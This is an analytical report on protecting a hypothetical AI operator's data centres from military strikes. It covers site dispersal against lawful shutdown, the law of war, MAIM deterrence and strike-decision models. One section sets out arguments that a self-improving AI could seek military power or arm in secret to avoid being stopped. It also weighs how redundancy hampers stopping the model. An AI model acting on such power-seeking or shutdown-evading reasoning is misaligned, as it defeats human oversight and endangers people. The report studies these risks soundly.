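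Russia stepped up its strikes on Ukrainian data centres and telecoms companies in mid-September, according to the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, cited in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine's digital infrastructure* (2026). On 23 September Russia destroyed the Kyiv data centre of MiroHost, a web-hosting company, but only about one client in twenty was affected. MiroHost had already reserved enough capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia to take over from its Ukrainian machines, according to a Scientific American article carried by Interfax-Ukraine (2026). The company's president, Oleksandr Olshansky, said this required roughly doubling its computing capacity.

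Two days later a drone hit a Kyiv business centre, killing four people and damaging a data centre owned by the telecoms company Datagroup. The company's services kept running from backup sites and its customers' data survived, according to TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026). Other providers did worse. About 100,000 households in and around Kyiv had internet problems after the attack of 23 September, and Ukraine's foreign minister said the strikes had disrupted air-raid warnings on mobile phones.

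Ukraine retaliated in October with drone strikes on Yandex, which runs much of Russia's everyday internet. The drones hit the company's sites at Sasovo and Kaluga and then, according to DCD's *Third strike on Yandex data center in Russia*, at Vladimir. KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions* reports that Yandex has only five large data centres. Email, payments and navigation failed across the country. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* reported that Russian state media had admitted several modules at Kaluga were out of service. Two of the three sites were still offline in mid-October, according to Oleg Shakirov, a cyber-policy researcher quoted in mitk.am's *Ինչու են տվյալների կենտրոնների վրա Ուկրաինայի կողմից հարվածները իրական խնդիր* (2026). The sites housed three supercomputers built from American chips that Russia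 can't easily replace.

On 14 October Ukrainian drones struck a data centre in the Saratov region belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. An executive said the strike had not affected operations, which is plausible because the site was still under construction. By the end of the month the attacks had spread to six regions and to facilities linked to the internet company VK and the Federal Tax Service, according to TechRadar's *Ukrainian drone strikes hit Russian data centers across six regions* (2026).

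Strikes on data centres have continued. CNews' *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026) reported that Russia attacked one in the Ukrainian city of Dnipro on 2 December, but did not give the extent of the damage. According to iDNES.cz's *Datová centra pod íránskou palbou*, Iran said in July that it had attacked Amazon again in the Gulf, and the United States hit an Iranian data centre.

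Most of these damage reports come from the companies and governments involved, which have reasons to distort them. Still, in these reports, data survival depended more on where the copies were kept than on how badly the building was damaged. MiroHost lost its whole site but kept about 95% of its clients in service because it had paid for machines in countries that Russia wasn't bombing. Some AWS customers lost data permanently because every copy was within range of the same drones.

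### Why data centres are hard to defend

In the Council on Foreign Relations article, Connor Martin says data centres are vulnerable because of their size, fixed position and interdependent systems. An ordinary data centre covers about 100,000 square feet. The Kaluga campus covers 1.4 million, roughly 18 football pitches, and Stargate UAE, an AI campus that Iran has threatened, was first planned to cover ten square miles. A drone doesn't have to be very accurate to hit something that large.

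A data centre cannot be moved out of danger, as bombers can, because it depends on the power lines, cooling and cables at its site. An attacker can photograph it from orbit, study it for months and rely on the same coordinates for years.

The cooling and power equipment is also a target, and an easier one than the servers. Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a 63-megawatt site like Kaluga must remove up to 63 megawatts of heat day and night. If the cooling stops, the machines must shut down within minutes or overheat. Mint (2026) points out that damage to cooling or power equipment can disable a facility whose servers are intact, and much of this equipment normally stands outdoors or on the roof.

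An attacker may be able to disrupt the site without touching it, by striking the power grid. The Record's *Russian missile barrage disrupts internet, customs databases in Ukraine* describes a grid attack that led to emergency blackouts of up to 12 hours and widespread internet outages. Dunmore's diesel generators would cover a blackout of that length, but in a longer one they would keep running only if fuel trucks could get through.

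Damage to power or cooling stops Dunmore's running instances and erases their unsaved work, but a fire in the server hall can also destroy the weights. Dunmore should plan separately for keeping the service running and for preserving the weights.

### Screens, sensors and burial

The cheapest measures protect outdoor equipment. Peter Judge, an analyst at the Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, recommends protective screens around generators and ventilation units, and nets or screens to hinder reconnaissance from the air. These could stop fragments from a near miss like the one that damaged the Amazon site in Bahrain. They won't stop a direct hit, and Olshansky says no fire-suppression system can handle one either.

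Radar, cameras and radio sensors can detect an approaching drone. A long-range drone of the Iranian Shahed type flies at about 180 kilometres an hour, so a sensor that spots it 10 kilometres away gives about 200 seconds' warning. That is enough time to get staff into a shelter and hand unfinished work to another site, but not to copy out a model, which takes hours. If outgoing data is limited to 1 megabit per second to prevent theft, only 25 megabytes can leave in 200 seconds. That is enough for a few million words of notes on what the instances were doing, but backups need to be stored elsewhere before an attack.

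Shooting down a drone is usually illegal for a private company. According to Interfax-Ukraine, aviation law generally forbids anyone to jam a drone's radio signals or shoot it down without official permission. In the United States, federal law treats a drone as an aircraft, so destroying one can be a serious crime, and a separate law bans private radio jammers. Congress has authorised certain federal agencies, and more recently trained state and local police, to stop dangerous drones, but it has not authorised data-centre operators to do so. These restrictions are reasonable because a jammer may also interrupt ambulance radios or an airliner's navigation, and a shot that misses may hit people or property. Jamming is also becoming less useful because some newer drones don't use a radio control link.

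Dunmore can therefore watch the sky, but it needs the armed forces or police for air defence. It should settle in advance whom to call and who may fire from its land. Relying on the state for air defence gives the government another hold over the site, because it can withdraw that protection.

Burying a data centre would protect its servers against drones and many missiles. The UAE is considering underground and blast-resistant construction, as well as dispersal, for its large AI project, according to The Times of Israel. Olshansky doubts that physical protection in a war zone is viable at all, and the article that quotes him treats deep burial as unrealistic. A buried data centre still needs power lines and a way to release tens of megawatts of heat, and an attacker can hit both at the surface.

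A backup is much easier to bury because it consists of a few drives that fit in a safe and produce no heat when switched off. Dunmore could cheaply store an encrypted copy in a disused mine.

### What a nuclear weapon would add

Nuclear blast is mainly a problem for sites that are close together, because one bomb could damage several of them. A 100-kiloton bomb, several times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, would wreck ordinary buildings out to about three kilometres if it exploded in the air. Sites a few hundred kilometres apart would not be damaged by the same blast, but an enemy with many warheads could target each one.

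An electromagnetic pulse affects a much larger area. When a nuclear weapon explodes high above the atmosphere, its radiation knocks electrons loose from the air below, producing an intense burst of radio energy. The first part of the pulse lasts less than a millionth of a second and can burn out electronics, especially those attached to long wires. A slower part drives currents through power lines and can damage the large transformers that feed the grid, which often take more than a year to replace. In 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton weapon 400 kilometres above the Pacific, and street lights failed in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away.

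From that height the pulse can reach everything within about 2,200 kilometres, so all three of Dunmore's sites might be damaged at once. The extent of the damage is uncertain because nobody has tested a modern data centre against such a pulse. Armed forces protect important equipment by enclosing it in metal and fitting filters wherever a wire enters. Optical fibre doesn't pick up the pulse. Shielding a whole campus would be expensive, but an unplugged drive in a sealed metal box would probably survive. Dunmore would also need to store a computer that could read it.

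### How many sites, and where

Adding sites makes the system harder to destroy but also harder to stop. Suppose each site has a 30% chance of being destroyed during a war, and a lawful stop has a 90% chance of working at each site. If the sites are independent, the chance of losing all *n* of them is 0.3^*n*, and the chance that the stop works at every site is 0.9^*n*.

| Sites | Chance of losing all of them | Chance that a stop works at all of them |
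|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 90% |
| 2 | 9% | 81% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 66% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 59% |

The stop has to work at every site, because any site left running would take over the work. Adding a second site reduces the chance of total loss by 21 percentage points and the chance of a complete stop by 9. Adding a third reduces them by a further 6.3 and 8.1 points, so Dunmore loses more than it gains.

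That comparison slightly undervalues the third site, because in many wars nobody will order a stop. Let *D* be the harm from losing every site, *S* the harm from a failed stop, and *q* the chance that someone with authority orders a stop during the war. Leaving theft and cost aside, a third site is worth having if 0.063*D* > 0.081*qS*. If *q* is 10%, this holds if a failed stop is less than 7.8 times as bad as losing every site. For a fourth site, the limit drops to 2.6 times. An operator who thought a failed stop was five times as bad would therefore choose three sites.

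These calculations assume that the sites are lost independently, but a shared enemy could attack them together. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) attributes the failure of standard cloud redundancy in Bahrain and the UAE to simultaneous damage at several sites. Suppose there is a 25% chance that an enemy targets Dunmore, and that each site would then have a 90% chance of being destroyed. Otherwise, each has a 10% chance, from stray missiles or fire. The risk to a single site is still 30% (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1), but the risk of losing all three is now 18.3% (0.25 × 0.9³ + 0.75 × 0.1³), nearly seven times the 2.7% in the table.

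Adding two more sites within the enemy's reach would only bring this down to about 15%. If Dunmore instead moved one of its three sites out of reach, so that that site's risk stayed at 10% whatever the enemy did, the chance of losing all three would fall to 2.1%. MiroHost did more or less this.

Peacetime faults can also affect every copy. In 2021 a fire at a data centre in Strasbourg took down more than 3.6 million websites, and many customers permanently lost data because their backups were in the same building, DW reported. Distance doesn't help if the sites share software or a supplier. A glitch at one AWS data centre in Northern Virginia took more than 6.5 million websites offline, according to Bisnow.

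Identical equipment at all three sites could share a flaw that makes the stop fail everywhere at once. If every failure came from such a flaw, the stop would work at all three sites 90% of the time and fail at all three 10% of the time. If failures were independent, those figures would be 73% and 0.1%. An air raid could also block the stop order by cutting the cables that carry it to a site that is still running.

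Dunmore can ease the conflict by separating running sites from stored copies. If it runs the model at two sites and keeps encrypted backups at three others that have no chips, all five copies would have to be destroyed for the model to be lost, but a stop would have to work at only two sites. Treating the sites as independent, the chance of losing the model is 0.2% and the chance of a complete stop is 81%. However, each backup adds a file that someone could steal or use to restart the system after a lawful stop, so the stop also has to cover the decryption keys.

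This arrangement also leaves a 9% chance that both running sites are gone and Dunmore has a model with nothing to run it on. Chips and power may be scarce by then. TechRadar reported that, after the October strikes, industry sources estimated that customers already occupied nearly 90% of Russia's cloud capacity, and that Moscow had only about 50 megawatts of unused data-centre capacity. President Putin also ordered private data centres to set aside 10% of their capacity for the state and hand it over within 24 hours of an instruction. An operator that wants to resume quickly needs to reserve machines before a war, preferably in a country whose government won't need them.

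A finished model is fairly easy to run at dispersed sites, since a 2-terabyte model fits in the memory of a single modern rack of AI chips. Training is harder to disperse because it needs thousands of chips working closely together, and according to Mint, small sites near users can't replace the large clusters. The law may also limit dispersal across borders. Ukrainian providers have backed up information on servers in the European Union, but Russia's rules on keeping data inside the country limit what its companies can do. Putting a site abroad also gives a second government the power to search it or switch it off.

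### When the law of war allows an attack

According to Kubo Mačák, a specialist in the law of war quoted by mitk.am, a data centre is a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage. This definition comes from a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Russia and Ukraine are parties to the addition. Iran, Israel and the United States are not, though most lawyers consider the definition binding on every state.

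The first condition depends mainly on what the site does. Mačák says there may be grounds to treat a data centre as a military target if the attacker knows that it stores military intelligence or powers military AI tools. A company that sells to an army can therefore make its own building a target. A cloud customer doing military work can also make the building that hosts it a target, even if others using the same servers don't know who it is. Andrew Reddie, a professor of public policy at the University of California quoted by iDNES.cz, notes that data centres can hold military and commercial information together, with no labels to distinguish them. Fear of what an AI model might do one day is a much weaker ground for attack under this test, however strongly a rival government feels it.

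Even if a site meets both conditions, the attacker must take feasible precautions to spare civilians, and must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. At a data centre, the obvious harm is to people in and around the building, like the four who died in Kyiv. The weight to give to failed payments or missing air-raid warnings is less clear. Many lawyers would count such effects if the attacker could foresee them, but states disagree about how indirect an effect can be and still count. Lawyers also disagree about whether the data itself is a civilian "object" whose loss counts.

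Iran said it hit the Bahrain site because of Amazon's ties to US military operations. Amazon runs some American military work, including intelligence functions that use Anthropic's Claude, according to Fortune. But The Intercept (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the damaged buildings did any of it. Pentagon contracts normally require suppliers to keep Pentagon data in the United States or on military premises unless an official approves another location. This makes Iran's claim less likely but does not disprove it. Iranian media also listed dozens of facilities belonging to American technology companies as suitable targets. The legal test for a target applies to each building, so a company's Pentagon contracts alone do not make all its buildings lawful targets.

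There was also some doubt about what Iran was aiming at. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence institute RUSI, describes the strikes in the UAE as highly likely to have been deliberate. Georgia Tech's article is less definite about whether the March strike in Bahrain was deliberate, although Iran claimed responsibility for it.

Russia's defence ministry has given a military reason for each of its strikes, usually that the site processed intelligence or supplied fast internet to the Ukrainian army. CNews repeats these claims without independent evidence. Ukrainian officials reported no sign of damage to military or state communications after the September attacks. That casts doubt on the military advantage, but it doesn't settle whether the strikes were lawful, because that depends on what the attacker could reasonably have expected beforehand.

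According to mitk.am, the strikes on Yandex were meant to disrupt military planning and communications, but a senior official familiar with the operation said that Ukraine also wanted to show Russia it could respond in kind. That motive weakens Ukraine's case, because the 1977 treaty forbids reprisals against civilian property and retaliation would not justify the strikes if the sites did no military work. Joseph Jarnecki, a researcher at RUSI, thinks the strikes probably broke the law. The United States defines lawful targets more broadly than most countries, including things that sustain an enemy's war effort, which would make it easier to justify attacking a company as central to the economy as Yandex.

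*Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, casts doubt on whether Iran or Russia would pay much attention to these distinctions. Dunmore should probably still keep any military work in a separate building, away from homes and its other customers, and be able to prove that it does. This would give a careful enemy less reason to hit the other sites and make it harder for a careless one to justify the attack afterwards.

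## Judging whether a rival state will strike first

A government that fears what a rival's AI may become has little legal excuse for bombing the building that houses it, but might do so anyway. The data-centre strikes of 2026 are weak evidence of whether it would, because they happened in wars that had started for other reasons. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations expects Ukraine's attacks to have minimal effect on the global AI race. An inspector judging whether a state would attack Dunmore to stop its project has to rely mostly on theory and comparisons with nuclear weapons.

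### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that great powers will deter one another from racing to superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the threat of sabotage gives states a reason not to seek dominance through AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that alone controlled a superintelligence might be able to disarm its rivals, and a state that built one and lost control of it might destroy them along with itself. Either outcome threatens the rivals' survival, so they will try to prevent it. They also have the means to do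 so, because an AI project needs large data centres that are easy to find and fairly easy to damage. Any government planning a bid for dominance must therefore expect others to wreck the project.

The threat is a series of increasingly violent attacks. The last column of the table shows roughly how each would look from inside Dunmore.

| Step | What the rival does | What Dunmore might notice |
|---|---|---|
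| Espionage | Recruits staff and reads internal messages | Probably nothing |
| Covert sabotage | Quietly degrades a training run or tampers with chips | A disappointing model, with no obvious cause |
| Open cyberattack | Disables cooling or power through the network | Sudden failures, perhaps at several sites |
| Strike on data centres | Sends drones or missiles | Fires and wrecked buildings |
| Wider hostilities | Attacks or threatens things unrelated to AI | A national emergency in which Dunmore is a minor concern |

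A rival that escalates gradually gives its target a chance to back down, and can check whether a milder attack has worked before trying a harsher one. Hendrycks and colleagues think strikes on buildings will probably be unnecessary. They want states to agree in advance on the steps of escalation, and to build AI data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. During the Cold War, each side kept enough weapons safe, mainly in submarines, to destroy the other even after a surprise attack, so attacking first was suicidal. Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, argues in his early 2026 essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses this logic. Nuclear peace, he writes, depended on neither side being able to strike first and get away with it, whereas MAIM needs both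 sides to be able and ready to strike first.

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, partly because a country that could block a counterattack might be tempted to start a war. Dunmore's defences, such as its weight enclaves, screens and spare sites, would likewise make it harder for a rival to cripple the project. If peace depends on the threat of sabotage, these defences would weaken it by making sabotage less of a threat.

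Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also at RAND, recommend roughly the opposite of MAIM in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to deter conflict by making its AI industry resilient. Mazarr's alternative combines resilience with formal promises by America and China not to attack each other's AI progress. Both proposals would suit an operator like Dunmore better than MAIM, but neither removes the danger while the resilience is being built.

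### Whether a rival could see the line

A threat works only if both sides know what triggers it. Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. He thinks this research would be visible from outside and would take months to produce a superintelligence. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis argues that this line is about as late as anyone could draw it. If the last stage takes weeks instead of months, the rival may not respond in time.

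Developers also approach the line gradually. Each new model speeds up AI research a little more than the last, so no single release gives a rival an obvious reason to attack. A company that only wants a better programming assistant will also end up with a better AI researcher. Abecassis adds that developers can't reliably predict what their next model will do, and that they often make a finished model considerably more capable by giving it better tools. Foreign intelligence services have to estimate all this from outside the company.

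Opinions differ on how accurately a rival would judge an AI project's progress. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review by the think tank IAPS, predicts that China will track American projects quite well, because American laboratories probably can't keep its spies out. But many influential people in China doubt that language models will ever lead to superintelligence, so they might see the progress without being alarmed. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns that a rival could miss a real advance or sabotage a project because of a false alarm.

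False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose 5% of large AI projects are dangerous to a rival state, and its spies raise alarms over 80% of the dangerous projects and 10% of the harmless ones. Among 1,000 projects, they would raise alarms over 40 of the 50 dangerous ones and 95 of the 950 harmless ones. Only 40 of the 135 alarms, or about 30%, would be correct, so a state that attacked after every alarm would hit a harmless project about 70% of the time.

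Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand them. The MIRI essay calls this circular. A state can't credibly threaten to punish violations it can't detect, and under this plan it can't detect them until the threat has secured inspections. It could instead threaten to attack something else, such as a power station or a harmless AI project, but that would be using blackmail to obtain inspections.

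Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering many of them in one place. Outsiders can monitor these activities more easily than a model's abilities. But states would give up advanced AI development altogether, including some of its benefits. The rule would also do little about finished models like Dunmore's, because a single rack is far harder to see from orbit than a training campus.

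### Whether sabotage works, and who believes the threat

Abecassis expects sabotage to delay a project but not end it. Developers watch a training run closely and save copies, so they can return to an earlier one if somebody corrupts the run. Attacks on equipment rarely reach all of it. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have hit. In the war games that Abecassis describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other in secret, and both continued more slowly.

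A delay can still be valuable. If a rival is six months behind, setting the leader back by six months removes the lead, at least until the next attack. But the threat of a delay seems a weak deterrent to a government that believes the prize is world dominance and that it can repair the damage.

Within weeks of the original proposal, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) published a RAND critique, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubting that anyone would believe the threat. They argued, as Mazarr restated in a later essay, that neither America nor China can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could also use it to block the attack, so the rival would have to strike early, when its evidence was weakest. The three researchers feared "a hair-trigger balance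 of AI terror", with each side studying the other's laboratories for signs of danger and misreading many of them.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered some of these objections in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. Rehman and colleagues had called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja replied that this confuses self-defence with aggression, since the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor. They conceded that few people yet see building a superintelligence as a grave provocation, but expected norms to change, as they did when nuclear deterrence, once considered absurd, became familiar. They also noted that intelligence agencies already have orders to spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks, so the lower steps of the ladder need no new policy.

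That last reply is the most persuasive, but it supports only part of the original claim. Agencies will probably sabotage important AI projects whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a doctrine. That doesn't mean the prospect of sabotage will stop anyone from racing. The reply about self-defence concerns who would be at fault, and two governments can each sincerely think the other is the aggressor.

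Open war looks much less likely than sabotage. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), conclude that the risk of preventive attack is low in absolute terms. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), give several reasons to doubt that a state would attack: leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not eliminate the programme, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over what looks like harmless research. But they also point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis rather than accept a shift in the balance of power. They think a government would be especially likely to take such a risk again if a rival's best AIs were visibly and rapidly improving themselves.

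### A simple model of the decision

Dunmore can't read a rival's mind, but it can work out which of its own choices would make an attack more attractive. In a minimal model, the rival strikes when

*s* × *p* × *L* > *C*

Here *s* is the chance that the strike succeeds, *p* is the chance that the project will bring disaster for the rival without a strike, *L* is the rival's loss in that disaster and *C* is the rival's loss from striking. The left side is the loss the rival can expect to avoid by striking. If *L* is 100, *p* is 0.3, *C* is 20 and *s* is 0.8, the left side is 24, so the rival strikes.

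If Dunmore hardens its sites until *s* falls to 0.4, the left side is 12 and the strike is no longer worthwhile. The rival breaks even when *s* is 20/30, about 0.67, so with these numbers even a modest improvement is enough.

But hardening takes time, and the rival can watch the work. A strike today would gain it 4 (24 − 20), whereas a strike after the work is finished would lose it 8 (12 − 20), so the rival has a reason to attack before then. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar point about AI projects in bunkers, which a rival can sabotage during construction.

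Hardening can also provoke a strike. Suppose the rival's estimate of 0.3 is an average: it thinks *p* is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.1, and expects to learn which within a year. No disaster can happen before then. If Dunmore leaves its sites as they are, the rival can wait and strike only if *p* turns out to be 0.5. A strike would then be worth 20 (0.8 × 0.5 × 100 − 20), so waiting is worth 10 on average, compared with 4 for striking now. But if Dunmore will finish hardening within the year, a later strike would only break even at *p* = 0.5. Waiting is then worth nothing, and the rival does better to strike now.

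| | Value of striking now | Value of waiting a year |
|---|---|---|
| Dunmore leaves its sites as they are | 4 | 10 |
| Dunmore hardens them within the year | 4 | 0 |

In the first row, the rival waits, and half the time it learns that it has no reason to attack. In the second row, it attacks at once.

The safest time to harden a site is before rivals take the project seriously. If the rival thinks *p* is only 0.1, a strike now would avoid an expected loss of 8 but bring a loss of 20, so the rival has no reason to hurry. Protection that Dunmore builds in from the start is therefore much less likely to provoke a strike than the same protection added after a breakthrough. Putting a backup in a safe is better still, because Dunmore can do it in an afternoon.

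Dunmore can also lower *p*. Convincing the rival that the chance of disaster is 0.15 reduces the left side to 12, exactly as halving *s* does, and the rival has no reason to strike before a promised inspection. It is difficult to prove this without handing over the weights. A suspicious government would want to see the machines in addition to getting remote attestation.

Mazarr includes hiding and dispersing parts of the AI industry among his measures for resilience, alongside reassurance. Secrecy and reassurance may conflict in practice. A hidden site lowers *s* for as long as it stays hidden, but a rival that finds it will probably assume the worst and raise its estimate of *p*.

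### What the model leaves out

In the model, a successful strike removes the whole danger. If it only delayed the project and removed half the danger, the left side would fall from 24 to 12, and the strike would do the attacker more harm than good. A strike might also increase the danger. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq put more effort into a secret weapons programme. A government whose data centres had been attacked might likewise speed up its AI project and spend less time on safety tests.

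The rival can also choose from more than one kind of attack. A cyberattack with only a 30% chance of success and a cost of 3 would avoid an expected loss of 9, for a net gain of 6. The rival would prefer this to the missile strike, which has a net gain of 4. Dunmore could therefore spend heavily on burial and still suffer a cyberattack, which is the more likely of the two.

Setting *C* at 20 also hides how the rival would estimate it. Against a nuclear-armed state, most of *C* comes from a small chance of an enormous disaster, such as a 1% risk of losing 2,000. If the rival's generals put the risk at 1.3%, *C* would be 26 and the rival would not strike. Nobody can estimate the chance of nuclear war that precisely, so the decision would depend on temperament and domestic politics at least as much as on arithmetic.

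*C* can also fall quickly, because once two countries are at war, bombing one more building brings the attacker little further harm. If *C* drops to 10, the rival strikes even a hardened site, because 12 is more than 10. In October 2026 Iran's security chief warned that data centres and undersea cables would be targets if the fighting resumed, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Dunmore should therefore review its precautions whenever a war looks likely, even one that has nothing to do with AI. Rendall and colleagues consider Taiwan the obvious place for such a war, because it makes much of the world's advanced chips and an AI race would add to existing tensions.

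Fear of disaster is only one motive for striking first. Burdette and Demelash think a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on human-level AI than to prevent a rival from getting one. In that case, *L* is the advantage the leader would lose if others caught up. An operator in second place might therefore be in more danger than the leading one, and an inspector who looked only for states that were behind and afraid would miss the threat from the leader.

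Finally, the model has only one decision and one decision-maker, but Dunmore's government is making the same calculation about the rival, and each side's preparations change the values in the other's calculation. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) treats the race between America and China as a series of moves, which is closer to the real problem. Still, no model can supply the values of *p* and *L*, and people who agree on the mathematics still disagree about them.

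### Automatic retaliation

Dunmore's government could raise *C* by promising to retaliate for any strike. In the example above, adding 5 to *C* would remove the rival's reason to attack. A rival might still hope that a surprise attack would leave nobody able to order retaliation, and automating it seems to solve that problem.

The Soviet Union built a system of this kind, called Perimeter, and put it into service in 1985. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes how it worked. The leadership first had to activate it, presumably in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and communications with the high command failed, a few duty officers in a deep bunker would decide whether to retaliate. They could launch special rockets that would fly across the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet planners had considered and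 rejected a fully automatic version.

Perimeter may have made the Soviet leadership less likely to start a war by mistake. A leader who expects to be dead in 15 minutes has to decide quickly whether a warning is real. If he knows that others can retaliate after his death, he can wait to find out. Soviet warnings had been wrong before. In 1983 a satellite system had mistaken sunlight on clouds for American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided that it was a false alarm. But Moscow kept Perimeter secret, so the system could not deter the Americans.

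Rendall and colleagues cite the system as a precedent for automating launch decisions, and think automation might attract weaker states that are losing ground. Several governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, but some nuclear powers might not do so.

Automatic retaliation for attacks on AI projects would rely on much weaker evidence than automatic retaliation for a nuclear strike. Few things resemble a nuclear explosion, but a cyberattack on Dunmore's cooling system can look like a broken pump, and investigators may need weeks to identify the attacker. Even a system with a 2% chance of a false trigger each year would have an 18% chance of attacking someone by mistake within ten years (1 − 0.98¹⁰).

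Perimeter also treated silence from headquarters as evidence that headquarters had been destroyed. If a government tied its retaliation to the loss of a regular signal from Dunmore's sites, a court-ordered shutdown would produce the same silence as an attack. Officials would hesitate to stop Dunmore for fear of starting a war. A government can get most of the deterrent effect without this risk by keeping its forces able to survive an attack and letting people decide whether to retaliate. Mazarr's proposal also depends on guaranteed retaliation, but doesn't require a machine to order it.

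### Whether an AI would seek military power

Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger argue in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, a 2019 book chapter, that an AI could become a combatant itself, not just something states fight over. A self-improving AI can achieve its goal, whatever that is, only if nobody stops it first. Governments might try, as might other AIs improving at the same time. The AI therefore has a reason to acquire the means to defeat them, by physical force or hacking, or at least to threaten them well enough to bargain.

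The strength of an AI's motive to seek military power would depend on how many rivals it had and how fast it improved. An AI that far outpaced everyone else within days might not need an army. A slower one would be vulnerable for longer, and might ally with a state and help build its weapons. Turchin and Denkenberger think even an AI with benevolent goals could seek military power, because it can't do any good if a rival destroys it.

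Their argument is a special case of the more general argument that power, resources and survival help with almost any goal. The general argument is plausible for an AI that pursues long-term goals, but not for one that finishes a limited task and stops. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review of the evidence by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. They also report that 40% of the AI researchers in a 2023 survey saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043, though these opinions are not evidence that an AI would choose weapons in particular.

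An AI that openly arms itself raises every rival's estimate of *p* in the strike model. If *p* rises to 0.6, even a hardened site with *s* at 0.4 is worth attacking, since 24 is again more than 20. An AI that wanted to survive might do better by making itself useful and accepting inspections. But an AI arming in secret would also behave this way in public.

States could also give AI military power without the AI seeking it. Rendall and colleagues expect governments that want more international influence to commission the most powerful systems, and such governments have an obvious military use for them. Rendall and colleagues also describe how humans and an AI could each have a reason to strike first, even if both would rather cooperate, because each fears that the other is about to act.

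So a rival that sees new radar, interceptors and automatic network defences around a data centre can't tell whether the staff or the AI asked for them. Dunmore could better answer that question if a named person had approved each system and could switch it off.

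## Deciding what the defences may do without a person

Dunmore has to decide in advance what its defensive software may do alone, because the person who approved it will probably be asleep if it is triggered at three on a Sunday morning. Brett Leatherman, who leads operations at the FBI's cyber branch, has said that intruders using an automated tool sometimes went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Launches Countershift to Combat AI-Driven Cyber-Attacks* (2026). Countershift, a 90-day campaign that began on 30 November, urges organisations to defend at machine speed, but also to settle who can act in an emergency and to require human approval for important decisions by AI tools, according to MeriTalk's *FBI Launches 90-Day Countershift Cyber Defense Campaign*. To follow all of this advice, Dunmore has to know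 which decisions are important. A decision's importance depends mostly on how much harm a mistaken response would do.

### Seven responses

The table lists Dunmore's main options, starting with those that do least harm if the alarm is false.

| Response | Case for machine speed | Can Dunmore undo it? | Who bears an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | An intruder may delete the traces within seconds | Yes, unless the recording has leaked | Users whose private work is in the log |
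| Alert | Attacks also come at night and at weekends | Yes | Staff, who may start ignoring alarms |
| Isolate a machine | The intruder could reach the next machine in minutes | Yes, usually in minutes | Customers whose tasks were on it |
| Revoke keys | A thief can use a stolen key from anywhere | Mostly, by issuing new ones | Staff and programs that lose access |
| Halt the system | Hijacked instances may be doing harm | The weights survive but unsaved work doesn't | Every customer, and whoever relies on them |
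| Erase data | A thief may be about to copy it | Only from a backup | The operator, its customers, and courts that need the evidence |
| Act against the attacker's computers | It might end the attack at its source | No | Strangers whose computers the attacker had hijacked |

Software should always record activity, because people can't follow an automated attack as it happens. Hugging Face reconstructed its July intrusion from more than 17,000 logged events, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says AI analysis did in hours what would usually take days. But Dunmore's logs would also contain its customers' questions and documents. *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, by Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, favours monitoring that shows people only what meets criteria everyone agreed beforehand. It cites ThinThread, an American surveillance system that kept data on individuals encrypted unless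 a judge found probable cause. The National Security Agency dropped ThinThread shortly before the attacks of September 2001 and later used a similar system without those protections. Dunmore could likewise keep its full recordings encrypted and give staff only the parts connected with an alarm.

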